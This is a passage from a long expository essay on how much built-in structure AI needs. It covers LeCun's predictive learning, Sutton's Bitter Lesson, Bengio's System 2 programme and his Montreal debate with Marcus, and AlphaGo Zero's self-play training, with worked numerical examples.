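For each gap, the network gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 words, and the probabilities add up to one. For the first gap it might give "milk" 0.3, "water" 0.1 and "cat" 0.05. The program then calculates the loss, usually as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the missing word. Here the missing word is "water", so the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and if the probability of "water" rises to 0.2, the loss falls to about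 1.6. "Milk" keeps a good share of the probability, because in other texts milk runs across the table. Over a very large number of sentences, the network can do well only if it learns a lot about jugs, liquids and tables, or at least about how people write about them.

In principle, a network can learn from video in the same way. In LeCun's favourite example, someone stands a pen on its end and lets go. The network takes in the frames up to that moment and predicts the brightness of every pixel in the frame half a second later. The program compares this prediction with the real frame and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference.

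The trouble is that the pen may fall in any direction. Suppose it falls left half the time and right half the time, and consider a pixel on the left that has the value 1 if the pen lands there and 0 if it does not. If the network predicts *p* for that pixel, its average squared error is

½(1 − p)² + ½p²

The average error is smallest when *p* is ½, where it equals 0.25. Predicting either 0 or 1 would give an average error of 0.5. The same holds for the matching pixel on the right, so training produces a picture that never occurs in reality, with two half-grey pens, one on each side.

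With words, the network avoids this by assigning a probability to each possible answer. It cannot do the same with images because there are too many to list. Even a 32-by-32 image whose pixels are all either black or white can take 2¹⁰²⁴ forms, a number with more than 300 digits. In 2019 LeCun gave this as the reason self-supervised learning worked for language but did not yet work well for images and video. He reduced the blur in his own video-prediction models by training a second network to classify predicted frames as realistic or not, but he did not regard the problem as solved.

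LeCun argued that prediction could produce common sense because common sense is the ability to fill in blanks. When people move their heads, nearby things shift more than distant ones, and the best explanation of how the view changes is that the world has depth. A system that learns to predict those changes must therefore represent depth somehow, even though nobody told it about a third dimension. It could learn in the same way that unsupported things fall and that an object hidden behind a computer is still there. These are close to items on Marcus's list, and LeCun expected a machine to learn them by watching.

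He supported this with an argument about quantities of information, which he illustrated with a cake. In reinforcement learning, a machine tries things and receives a reward, which is a single number and often arrives only after many actions. In supervised learning, it receives the right answer each time, but picking one of a dozen categories conveys less than four bits. A machine that predicts video gets millions of numbers to check itself against in every second. So predictive learning was the body of the cake, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry. (He insisted that the cherry was not optional.)

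The comparison is suggestive, but it measures the amount of data rather than how much of it is useful. Most of the numbers in a video are either redundant, because the wall looks the same as it did a moment ago, or unpredictable, like the exact movement of leaves in the wind. A network can use much of its capacity on such details. How much it learns about gravity depends on how much gravity affects its score, and someone has to choose how it is scored. That choice is one way a designer's judgement still shapes what the network learns, though LeCun could rightly reply that it is a small choice compared with writing down a theory of objects.

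### What LeCun thought was missing

Like Marcus, LeCun was dissatisfied with the AI of 2017. He opened the Brown lecture by saying that "AI systems today suck". Nearly all applications in use relied on supervised learning, which took thousands of labelled examples to teach a machine a category, and no robot was nearly as agile as a cat. He agreed with the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum that no existing system was real AI. Synced reports that in October 2017, the month of the NYU debate, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton agreed at a conference in Montreal that deep learning research was no longer advancing rapidly.

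He located the gap in what he called a world model. This is a function that takes the present state of the world and a possible action, and predicts the next state:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

An agent with such a model can predict the results of different sequences of actions and choose the best one before acting. LeCun said, admitting he was half joking, that a driving system that learned only by trial and reward would have to drive off a cliff about 50,000 times to learn that this was a bad idea, and another 50,000 times to learn how to avoid it. Most people learn to drive in 20 or 30 hours and never go over a cliff, because they already know what will happen if they turn the wheel. Engineers had used such models for planning since the 1960s, including for rockets, but they wrote the equations by hand. LeCun wanted machines to learn *f* by observation, but he said nobody knew how to do this.

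LeCun's complaints overlapped heavily with Marcus's. Both wanted systems that needed less data, understood everyday physics and could plan. Marcus saw the gaps as a reason to build in more structure, while LeCun saw them as a sign that the field was training its machines on the wrong task.

Their positions were closer on reasoning than on physics. In the 2019 Lex Fridman Podcast episode, LeCun had no doubt that neural networks could reason, since the brain does. For him, the open question was "how much prior structure" a network needed for reasoning to emerge from learning. He thought it would need a working memory and a way to return to that memory repeatedly to update what it knew. This is a concession of sorts, because designers build in a working memory before learning begins, although it contains no knowledge of any particular subject.

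He also left open how much structure animals need. In the lecture that Vodrahalli recorded, he posed this as a question and called it the old nature–nurture debate. In a longer version in the Brown lecture, he asked whether the brain has one learning algorithm, fifty, or no underlying principle at all. These questions suggest that he was not certain the innate part was tiny.

### Language as problem number 300

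Near the end of the Stanford discussion, LeCun said that language was "not that complicated" and not crucial to general intelligence. He said orangutans are almost as intelligent as people and have no language. According to *Language is the next frontier*, a foldl.me blog post about the event, he ranked language "number 300 in the list of 500 problems" that researchers faced, although he had regularly called it the next frontier of AI around 2014. Manning answered that language lets individuals share what they know, which makes a society more intelligent than its members.

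The orangutan shows that a good deal of intelligence is possible without language, but language may still be a good place to start building a machine. An orangutan can learn only from its own life and from watching others, whereas a machine can learn from what millions of people have written. LeCun's own explanation of why words were easier to predict than images also favored starting with language. Self-supervised learning went on to have its greatest success there, which supported his theory of learning more than his ranking of problems.

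In 2019 he replied that BERT had only a shallow understanding of text. He thought a system would have to connect words to something like sight to reach human-level intelligence, because so much of what people know about the world is never written down.

### The Twitter dispute of 2018

Marcus and LeCun both thought that current deep learning was not enough, and much of their argument after Marcus's November 2018 tweet about Bengio was personal. In his Nautilus essay, Marcus complains that LeCun accused him of hating deep learning and said that someone who did not develop algorithms had no right to criticise them. LeCun's tweets make the second point more reasonably. He granted that a critic does not have to offer an alternative, but said that a person gets credit for solving a problem only by proposing a solution.

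The substantive disagreement between Marcus and LeCun was about what "deep learning" meant. Marcus used the term for a technique of perceptual classification, which would obviously have to be supplemented to handle reasoning. LeCun defined it as gradient-based learning of non-linear functions, so the method needed for reasoning might turn out to be more deep learning.

LeCun's definition is broad, but it excludes roughly what Marcus wanted to add. In 2019 LeCun said that models of reasoning based on logic are discrete and therefore incompatible with gradient-based learning. If a program's output depends on whether a statement is true or false, a slight change to a weight usually makes no difference until, at some point, the output flips, so gradient-based learning has no slope to follow.

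Marcus pointed to a 2015 *Nature* article in which LeCun, Bengio and Hinton called for new paradigms to "replace" rule-based manipulation of symbols. LeCun dismissed Marcus's defence of hybrid systems as "mostly wrong", according to Marcus's later Noema essay, *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*. But The Next Web reported that, during the dispute, LeCun also tweeted that CherryPi, the program his own laboratory had built to play the strategy game StarCraft, was "largely rule based".

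That isn't really a contradiction, since a laboratory that wants to win at StarCraft this year may well write rules even if its director thinks rules will never lead to general intelligence. Dietterich drew the same distinction in an email that Marcus quotes. He thought most people in machine learning considered symbolic rules very useful for engineering but too heavy-handed to contribute to a plausible theory of general intelligence.

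Marcus proposed a way out of the quarrel over words. He wrote that what matters is whether some parts of the system that eventually works do the job of variables and operations, whatever people call the system. This is a better question than whether deep learning suffices, because an experiment could answer it. He also tweeted that he would eat his hat, or give a large sum to charity, if someone showed him a deep net that could invent mathematics and astronomy. Settling that wager would also depend on the definition of "deep net", since the two men might not have agreed on whether a network that writes and runs its own programs is one.

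### Sutton's bitter lesson

LeCun's argument was mostly about how learning ought to work. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, reached a similar conclusion from the history of the field. In *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay published in March 2019, he claimed that over 70 years, general methods that use more computation had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge, "and by a large margin" (Sutton, 2019).

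He gave four cases. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In Go, the same thing happened twenty years later, this time with learning by self-play as well. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models defeated systems that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep learning replaced programs that looked for edges and other features that people had chosen.

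Sutton attributed the pattern to the falling cost of computation. Researchers work as though their computing power will stay the same, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But if the cost halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years, and methods that can use it overtake the others. Building in knowledge is satisfying and helps at first, but later it gets in the way, partly because it makes a system too complicated to benefit from more computing power.

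Sutton's conclusion from this bears directly on Marcus's list. He wrote that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. They should build in only the methods by which a system can discover such things. LeCun took the same position at NYU, although the two men preferred different kinds of learning. Sutton had spent his career on reinforcement learning, which LeCun called the cherry on the cake.

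The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*, accepting that Sutton had many good examples but disputing what they showed. According to Bailey's summary in *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), Brooks argued that search and learning succeeded in these cases only because people made ingenious choices about design and architecture, so none of them was pure search or pure learning. TechTalks' *The real “Bitter Lesson” of artificial intelligence* (2022) mentions convolutional networks and translational invariance among Brooks's examples.

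Sutton's essay is open to this objection. It advises against building in symmetries, but it also says that modern vision systems use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", and translational invariance is a symmetry. Still, Brooks's reply does not refute the trend toward less built-in knowledge. A vision system with convolution contains much less human knowledge about images than one with hand-made detectors for edges and cylinders, and it works much better. Sutton's argument requires only that the useful amount of built-in knowledge has kept shrinking, even if it never reaches zero.

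The game programs raise a similar problem. Sutton counts search as a general method, so he can claim AlphaZero as support for his side. Marcus can claim it too, because he counts the same search as innate machinery that programmers wrote and the system did not learn. They agree about how the program works but disagree about whether a technique that people designed, and that applies to many games, belongs with learning or with structure. No further result in chess or Go could settle that disagreement.

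Marcus replied that Sutton's examples come from closed domains. In chess and Go, the rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and a computer can easily play millions of practice games. In Nautilus he had already objected that most tasks offer less complete information than Go. LeCun agreed about games. At Brown he said that reinforcement learning worked well there because the actions are discrete, the world is fully observable and a computer can run it very fast, while "you cannot run the real world faster than real time". But Marcus's reply fits only half of Sutton's cases. Speech and photographs are not closed in the way that Go is, because nobody can list every accent or every street scene in advance, although the task of picking the right words or the right label was closed.

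Large language models later became the most awkward case for Sutton's thesis. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him about them in the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he said that they use enormous amounts of computation, as the bitter lesson recommends, but also absorb enormous amounts of human knowledge, because people wrote the text they are trained on. He expected that systems which learn from their own experience would eventually overtake them, and that this would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

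That answer uses "human knowledge" more broadly than the dispute between Marcus and LeCun requires. Nobody wrote the rules of grammar or the behaviour of liquids into a language model's design. In Marcus's formula, text written by people counts as experience (*e*), not innate knowledge (*k*). A language model may therefore be a good example of learning without innate knowledge of the subject, even if it relies heavily on human help.

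## Bengio's case for reasoning within deep learning, and the Montreal debate

Bengio agreed with LeCun and Sutton that machines should learn most of what they know, but he did not think larger models and more computation would be enough. He made his case on 11 December 2019, twelve days before he debated Marcus, in a keynote at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019) reports the talk. He made much the same argument two months later in a New York lecture, using the slides *Deep Learning for System 2 Processing* (Bengio, 2020).

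### What deep learning did well and what it lacked

Psychologists distinguish System 1 thinking, which is fast, intuitive and unconscious, from System 2 thinking, which is slow, deliberate and step-by-step. Bengio's example was driving. A driver in a familiar neighbourhood can chat with passengers and hardly think about the route, but in a strange city has to concentrate, read the signs and check a map. Bengio thought current deep learning was good at System 1, and he wanted future deep learning to handle System 2 tasks too, such as programming, planning and using logic.

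He connected System 2 with the trouble neural networks have outside their training distribution, the range of cases they learned from. The strange city is outside the driver's training distribution, so the driver copes by thinking consciously. Bengio proposed that System 2 might have evolved because people and animals keep meeting new conditions, often created by what other people and animals do, that they cannot handle by habit alone.

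Bengio thought that standard practice in machine learning hid this weakness. Engineers usually shuffle their data before splitting it into a training set and a test set, so that both come from the same distribution. Suppose a hospital replaced its scanner halfway through the period its records cover. After shuffling, each set contains an equal mix of images from the two scanners, and nothing in the data shows the network that a change took place. Bengio wanted to keep the information about such changes and use it to learn how the world changes.

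Bengio rejected one popular answer to the problem, which was to increase the data, the models and the computing power, or "just get a bigger brain". He objected that existing systems needed much more data than people do, made stupid mistakes and coped badly with changes in distribution. In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, the fullest statement of the programme, Goyal and Bengio (2020) called more data and computing "important but insufficient" without further priors.

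Goyal and Bengio also weakened this claim by accepting a description of priors as "training data in disguise", which means that more data can make up for weak priors. They noted that even good priors may help less when the dataset is very large. Their case for new priors is therefore strongest where a system has only a few examples of a new situation, and they wanted researchers to test it there. It applies less to a system whose training data is so broad that few situations are new to it.

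The other answer was to go back to classical AI, with its hand-written rules. Bengio listed what he thought that approach lacked: efficient learning from large amounts of data, concepts anchored in perception, a way to handle uncertainty, and an efficient way to search. Search is a serious practical problem because if ten rules could apply at every step of an argument, there are a million possible six-step arguments, and most don't reach a useful conclusion. People seem to have hunches about which steps are worth trying, and Bengio wanted a trained System 1 to supply those hunches.

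But the same slide listed what he wanted to keep from the classical programme, including "manipulating variables, instances, references & indirection". Variables and instances are two of the four parts of symbol manipulation as Marcus defines it. Bengio used the word "rule" at NeurIPS but quickly explained that he did not mean it in the classical sense. When someone in the audience called his proposal a hybrid, he rejected the label.

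### Attention and named objects

Bengio expected to get variables and references from attention, a mechanism that he had helped to introduce in a 2014 paper on machine translation. It lets one part of a network choose, case by case, which other parts to read from. Each item on offer has a key and a value, both of which are lists of numbers. The part that wants information sends out a query, another list of numbers, and the network computes

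Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Multiplying the query by each key gives every item a score, which is high when the query and key match. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, stops the scores from growing just because the keys are long. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results are positive weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted average of the values.

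Suppose part of a network predicts where falling things will land, and it uses the height of whatever is falling. The available objects are a ball at 2 metres, a hand at 1 metre and a lamp at 3 metres. Their keys match the query with scores of 4, 1 and 0. These scores give weights of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, and the weighted average height is 1.97 metres. If training raises the ball's score to 10, the average is 2.00 metres to two decimal places, and the network has in effect selected the ball and copied its value.

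The weights change smoothly as the scores change, so the network can learn what to attend to by gradient descent. This partly answers LeCun's complaint that logic is too discrete for gradient-based learning, since the network can learn to make a nearly all-or-nothing choice in gradual steps.

The receiving part now has a height of 2 metres but no information about what is at that height. Bengio's solution was to send the key along with the value, to serve as a name. Programmers call this indirection, where a program refers to an item by a name or an address and looks up the contents when it needs them. In an ordinary network, each unit always reads from the same units in the layer below. With keys and values, the same computation can apply to a ball now and to a plate a moment later, if both have the kind of key it requires. Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*,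 compared the items to variables in a programming language, which serve as interchangeable arguments of a function. They added that both the name and the value are still patterns of numbers spread over many units.

### The consciousness prior

Bengio also assumed that a network should attend to only a few concepts at a time. In *The Consciousness Prior* (2017), he started from a neuroscience theory that treats consciousness as a bottleneck. In this theory, a few items win the competition for attention at any moment, and the brain broadcasts them to its other parts, where they influence what happens next. Bengio argued that this restriction suits the world, even for a brain with billions of neurons, because a useful thought needs only a few concepts.

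Bengio's example was the sentence "if I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground". It is very likely to be true even though it mentions very few things, leaving out details such as the colour of the ball and the day of the week. No statement this brief works for pixels, because the brightness of three pixels isn't enough to predict where the ball will end up.

Mathematically, the assumption is that the joint probability of all the high-level variables is a product of factors, each of which involves only a few of them:

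P(x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

Researchers call this a sparse factor graph. One factor might cover two yes-or-no variables, whether I let go of the ball and whether it ends up on the ground. Its value could be 0.01 if I let go and the ball doesn't end up on the ground, and 1 for every other combination. This structure greatly reduces how much a system has to learn. A table for every combination of 20 yes-or-no variables has over a million entries, while 30 factors with three variables each have 240 in total.

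Bengio distinguished this from a stricter assumption, common at the time, that high-level variables are independent of one another. The ball and the hand are separate things, but the ball's position depends a good deal on what the hand does.

It is hard to say how well the assumption fits everyday knowledge. The ball will not reach the ground if it is on a string, if there is a table underneath, or if it is full of helium, and each exception adds another variable. Bengio could reply that the rule only has to be probable, and that people usually ignore the exceptions until one matters. A harder problem is that the prior specifies how high-level variables are connected but not what they are. A network given only pixels still has to discover that balls and hands exist.

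The proposal is less ambitious than the word "consciousness" suggests. Bengio wanted to identify what conscious processing does for an animal, such as selecting a few items and keeping them in short-term memory, and to build those functions into machines. He described this as getting "the magic out of consciousness". The prior does not imply that a machine with such a bottleneck would feel anything.

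### Telling cause from effect

Bengio's most worked-out example of learning from change concerned causes. If rain and open umbrellas go together, observations from a single, stable period cannot in general show which causes the other. A model can describe the data equally well in either direction:

P(A, B) = P(A) P(B | A) = P(B) P(A | B)

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, pointed out that the two descriptions behave differently when something changes. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and people carry open umbrellas on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. In the rainy season, it rains on 60% of days. A model that predicts umbrellas from rain has to change only its chance of rain, from 20% to 60%, because people still respond to rain as they did before. A model that predicts rain from umbrellas has to change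 three numbers. The share of umbrella days rises from 26% to 58%, the chance of rain on an umbrella day from 69% to 93%, and the chance of rain on a day without umbrellas from 3% to 14%. With fewer numbers to change, the first model should need fewer new examples.

They tested this with artificial data. Two variables, A and B, each had ten possible values, and A always caused B in the program that generated the data. The researchers trained two models on a large number of examples, one that treated A as the cause and one that treated B as the cause. They then changed the probabilities of A at random, left the effect of A on B alone, and let both models adapt to new examples one at a time by gradient descent. After each step they scored the models on 10,000 other examples. They repeated this for 100 changes to each of 100 starting distributions, for a total of 10,000 runs.

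The model with the right causal direction adapted faster. The gap was widest within the first 10 to 20 examples, and after enough examples the two models did equally well. This happened because the right model had fewer numbers to relearn. For a variable with N values, it had to re-estimate N − 1 numbers, while the wrong model had to re-estimate N² − 1. Here N was 10, so the right model had to re-estimate 9 numbers and the wrong one 99.

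In a second experiment, the learner used this difference to work out the direction for itself. It held a degree of belief that A causes B, σ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)), which started at 0.5. In each episode both models adapted to a few examples from a new distribution, and the learner added up how well each had predicted them along the way. If Δ is the difference between the two totals (in log-likelihood), the slope of the loss with respect to γ is

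σ(γ) − σ(γ + Δ)

For example, if γ is 0 and the right model is ahead by 1, the slope is 0.5 − 0.73 = −0.23, so gradient descent raises γ and with it the belief that A causes B. The learner was not told what had changed in any episode, but its belief rose from 0.5 to 1 within 500 episodes, whether the variables had ten values or a hundred.

The result depends on where the change occurs. If people's response to rain had changed instead of the weather, the right model would have had little advantage. With ten values, it would have had to relearn 90 numbers, compared with 99 for the wrong model. The method therefore relies on the world changing in only a few places at a time. Bengio and colleagues defended that assumption by arguing that an agent can usually affect only a few things at once.

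The learner also received A and B ready-made, whereas a robot receives pixels and sounds. In a further experiment, the researchers mixed the two variables by a rotation and had the learner find the angle that separated them. It succeeded, but it had only one number to learn. The researchers called the work a first step and said it needed larger causal graphs and richer data. Even in small cases the method was slow, because the learner had to train both models on each new distribution to see which adapted faster. *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations* (2022) therefore proposes measuring how well each model generalises instead of comparing how fast they adapt.

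### Modules that rarely interact

If the world changes in only a few places at a time, a network should be able to update one part of what it knows without disturbing the rest. Goyal, Lamb and colleagues designed an architecture called Recurrent Independent Mechanisms (RIMs) to do this. Their example was two balls bouncing around a box, which move independently except when they collide. In a standard recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward, every unit can influence every other. To represent five separate processes properly, such a network would have to learn to set 80% of its connections to zero.

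RIMs start with the separation in place. The network consists of several small recurrent modules, perhaps six, each with its own weights. At every step, each module compares a query with the input, and the few with the best matches become active. These modules read the input and update their memories, while the others keep theirs unchanged. The active modules then use attention again to read from the rest, so that a module following one ball can get information about the other when the two are about to collide. The modules develop their specialisations during training. *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2021), which kept a similar design, calls the two steps input attention and communication attention.

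In one test the network received a short sequence of characters, then a long run of blanks, and then had to reproduce the characters. Training used 50 blanks. With 200, RIMs still had an error of 0.00 in all four versions the researchers tried, because the modules with nothing to do during the blanks kept their memories unchanged. The error of a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the usual recurrent design, rose from 0.00 to 3.56 or 4.32, depending on its size. The error of a transformer, the architecture behind GPT-2, rose to 0.54.

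Another test gave less clear results. The networks learned to recognise handwritten digits from images of 14 by 14 pixels, which they read one pixel at a time, and then had to recognise larger versions. The table gives the percentage they got right.

| Network | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIMs, 4 of 6 modules active | 90.0 | 73.4 | 38.1 |
| RIMs, 5 of 6 active | 88.3 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
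| RIMs, all 6 active | 85.5 | 56.2 | 30.9 |
| LSTM (larger version) | 84.5 | 52.2 | 21.9 |
| Transformer | 91.2 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

With four active modules, RIMs did much better than the alternatives on the larger images. With five, they did worse than the LSTM at 19 by 19 and about the same at 24 by 24. So the benefit depended on how many active modules the designers chose, and even the best version failed on most of the largest images.

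After training on four balls, RIMs also predicted the motion of six to eight balls better than an LSTM did, and replacing the LSTM in an Atari-playing system with RIMs improved its scores in many games. These results support the idea that modules can help when conditions change, but they come from small artificial tasks, and none of the tasks involved what people would ordinarily call reasoning. Goyal and colleagues said they aimed to show that the approach was versatile, not to beat the best systems. In their later paper, Goyal and Bengio acknowledged that it was still an open question how to combine their various priors efficiently in one system.

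### Common ground in Montreal

*The Best Way Forward For AI* lists the reading that Bengio and Marcus each suggested before the debate. Bengio was presenting a new research programme, and his six items all date from 2017 to 2019. They include the NeurIPS talk and the papers on the consciousness prior, causal adaptation and RIMs. Marcus was defending a position he had held for twenty years, and four of his seven items were his own publications from 1998 to 2004.

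Marcus and Bengio agreed that networks generalised badly beyond their training distribution and needed to get better at recombining familiar concepts and distinguishing causes from correlations. In *The Next Decade in AI*, which he finished two months after the debate, Marcus quoted Bengio's causal paper as evidence that current methods "seem weak" outside the training distribution. Goyal and Bengio cited Marcus's 1998 work when they discussed systematic generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of known parts. According to *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, the debate was "remarkably civil", and both men accepted that the two camps needed to work together.

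Marcus said he was "quite sympathetic" to Bengio's work on causes and modules but thought that "stronger medicine may be needed". He guessed that networks would not master causality without some innate constraint on how they represent causal knowledge. Bengio's experiment is consistent with that guess, because its designers had already divided each model into a cause and an effect, and the learner only had to decide which was which. But this is a much weaker constraint than a built-in theory of what causes what, and Bengio would not have objected to it.

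Smith's report that the two found common ground on hybrid systems needs some qualification, because Bengio had rejected the word "hybrid" less than two weeks earlier. He was willing to combine deep learning with goals and ideas from classical AI, but he did not want to attach a separate rule-based program to a neural network, which is what many people understood by a hybrid.

### How many priors, and of what kind

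The clearest disagreement was about how much to build in. Bengio accepted convolution, with its "three lines of code", but was wary of larger priors. In his slides, he argued for small priors because evolution is more likely to discover a simple prior than a complicated one, and because a less specialised prior is useful in more situations.

Marcus replied that he "wouldn't worry so much about the bits", citing the 90% of the genome that is expressed in the developing brain. He added that many of those genes are active only in particular areas, and that the genome is a compressed set of instructions that can produce a great deal of structure. The geneticist Kevin Mitchell supported him after the debate, writing that the genome cannot specify every neuron's position and connections, but that its rules leave plenty of room for innate priors.

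This answers one version of Bengio's worry. The human genome has about three billion letters, and at two bits a letter it could hold about 750 megabytes, far more than three lines of code. So biology does not limit us to a handful of tiny priors. The 90% figure shows less than it seems to, because many genes active in the brain do routine work that every cell needs. And Bengio's two reasons were about finding and reusing good priors, not storing them. Marcus's better point was that researchers should ask which priors help learning most, however many bits they take.

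Bengio, like Marcus, wanted more than a few priors. Goyal and Bengio proposed six new ones for higher-level cognition, including the assumptions that high-level variables play a causal role, that changes come from interventions on a few causes, and that explanations run through short causal chains. Another is that knowledge is "defined over abstract variables, and can be applied on different instances", which is almost exactly what Marcus meant by operations over variables.

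Their lists differ mainly in kind. Bengio's priors describe the form of knowledge, such as how many variables a piece of knowledge connects, and would apply equally to cooking and chess, whereas several of Marcus's items describe the contents of the physical world, such as objects, places, paths and obstacles. Goyal and Bengio hoped that a few principles could explain intelligence, "rather than an encyclopedic list of heuristics". Marcus thought it was a waste of effort to learn from experience that hidden objects continue to exist, because this is true everywhere and people already know it.

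### Is passing variables by name symbol manipulation?

In Montreal, Bengio discussed techniques that would let a network pass variables by name. Marcus welcomed this because it is a standard technique in symbol manipulation. In some early programming languages, a program could give a procedure the name of a variable instead of its current value, and the procedure looked up the value when needed. Bengio's keys are meant to serve a similar purpose.

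Three of the four parts of symbol manipulation have fairly close counterparts in his scheme. A query for a falling thing acts as a variable, the ball is an instance, and the attention that connects them is a soft binding. In the earlier example, the network received 1.97 metres when the ball was at 2 metres because it had mixed in a little of the hand's and the lamp's positions. A computer program would never bind a variable 94% to one object and split the remaining 6% between two others, but training can shrink this difference.

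The fourth part, the operation, fits less well. A trained module will accept any object whose key matches its query, but it isn't guaranteed to work correctly on objects unlike those in its training data. Marcus valued symbols mainly for that guarantee. So a network that passes variables by name has much of the machinery of symbol manipulation but may still lack the main benefit.

In the written exchange after the debate, Bengio bet that variants of deep learning could achieve the "symbolic-like computation" that people may perform, using a very different substrate than classical AI. He expected these variants to share human limitations, such as managing only a few levels of recursion, and to avoid the classical problem of searching through too many possibilities.

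Marcus has described this position differently over time. In Nautilus in 2018, he wrote that Bengio was "pretty much saying the same thing" Marcus had said six years before. In February 2020, he cited Bengio's remarks about variables as a sign that relations between the two camps were improving. In Noema in 2022, he wrote that Bengio had "explicitly denied the need for symbol manipulation" in their debate, but added that Bengio's work by then looked to him like an attempt to implement it.

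Marcus's 2020 and 2022 descriptions each capture part of what Bengio believed. Bengio wanted networks to do what symbols do in a program, but he denied that they needed the machinery of classical AI to do it. Marcus emphasised the first point in 2020 and the second in 2022. The 2022 description is misleading on its own because it omits that Bengio had explicitly asked for variables, instances and references.

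### The argument about what "deep learning" means

The written exchange began on 26 December with a post by Marcus on what he called "the deep learning pivot". Bengio replied the same day. Marcus answered on 27 December with *A research program is not a set of techniques*. Bengio then posted his definition of deep learning, and Marcus ended the exchange on 1 January with a piece on science, engineering and terminology.

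Marcus used "deep learning" to mean the systems of the day, which were mostly good at classification, as he had in his quarrel with LeCun. In his view, if Bengio now wanted variables, causal models and separate modules, he had moved on from deep learning. Bengio saw deep learning as a continuing research programme. Goyal and Bengio describe its original goal as discovering a hierarchy of representations, with abstract concepts of the kind we put into words at the top. On that account, the networks of 2019 were an incomplete version of deep learning, and System 2 had been part of the plan from the start. By Marcus's recollection in MIT Technology Review, Bengio said in Montreal that deep learning's only commitment was to be neurologically based. LeCun's definition from the year before was nearly as broad.

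Both usages make it too easy to be right. If "deep learning" means the techniques of a particular year, any major advance shows that deep learning was not enough. If it means whatever brain-inspired learning methods researchers develop next, it can hardly fail unless something that does not learn or does not use networks works better. Bengio's usage is closer to how scientists normally treat the name of a field. But Marcus had reason to complain, because companies were making claims about the systems they already had, and a broad definition lets researchers take credit for abilities their systems do not yet have.

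Much of the Montreal dispute was therefore about the meaning of "deep learning". Marcus later summarized the question as whether big data and deep learning alone are enough for AGI. Bengio had already said at NeurIPS that big data was not enough. Whether deep learning is enough depends on what the term covers, but both men thought the systems of 2019 were insufficient.

They still disagreed about what researchers should do. Marcus wanted them to build explicit symbolic operations and large stores of machine-readable knowledge into their systems, writing some of that knowledge by hand. Bengio wanted them to design general priors, train networks in environments that keep changing, and let the networks learn the rest. A laboratory with a limited budget would have to choose between these plans.

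Bengio also made a prediction that distinguishes his approach from Marcus's. A program with true recursion handles a sentence with ten nested clauses as reliably as one with two, if it has enough memory. Bengio expected his networks to lose track after a few levels, as people do. He considered this limit acceptable in a machine that reasons like a person, but it would be a defect in the kind of AI Marcus wanted, whose reasoning people could rely on. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, later allowed researchers to test both expectations on something much closer to System 2 than bouncing balls.

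## Whether successful systems came to need more or less built-in structure

Thirteen days after Marcus and LeCun debated at NYU, DeepMind announced a result that seemed to favour LeCun. Its new Go program, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described the program as starting "tabula rasa" (from a blank slate) in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Marcus thought this was an overstatement, and much of his 2018 paper on innateness is a reply to it.

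### How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search program. The network takes in a board position *s* and the moves that led to it. It gives a probability to each possible move, and a score for the position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win):

(p, v) = f(s)

The search explores a tree whose branches are possible moves, replies and further replies. It works by repeated simulations. Each one starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position it has not examined before. The network scores that position, and the search updates the average score, *Q*, of every move along the way. At each branching point the search picks the move with the highest value of

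Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

where *P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it, and *c* sets how much to explore. Suppose *c* is 1 and there have been 100 visits. Move A has a probability of 0.5, 80 visits and an average score of 0.50, so its total is 0.56. Move B has a probability of only 0.1 and an average of 0.40, but the search has tried it just three times, so its total is 0.65 and it gets the next simulation. If B still averages 0.40 after six visits, its total falls to about 0.54 and the search returns to A.

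After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program chooses a move according to how often the search tried each one. These visit counts are usually a better guide than the network's first guess, so the program uses them to train the network. If the network gave a move 50% and the search spent 80% of its visits there, gradient descent pushes the network towards 80%. It also pushes the score *v* towards the final result of the game, *z*. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, the loss is

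L = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

where π is the share of visits each move received. A better network makes the search stronger, and a stronger search gives the network better targets. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, summed this up by calling the program its own teacher.

The program began with random moves. It overtook the Lee Sedol version after 36 hours, and the 100–0 match came after three days and 4.9 million games of self-play. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. The researchers also trained an identical network on expert human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day, which suggests that human examples were unnecessary, at least for Go.

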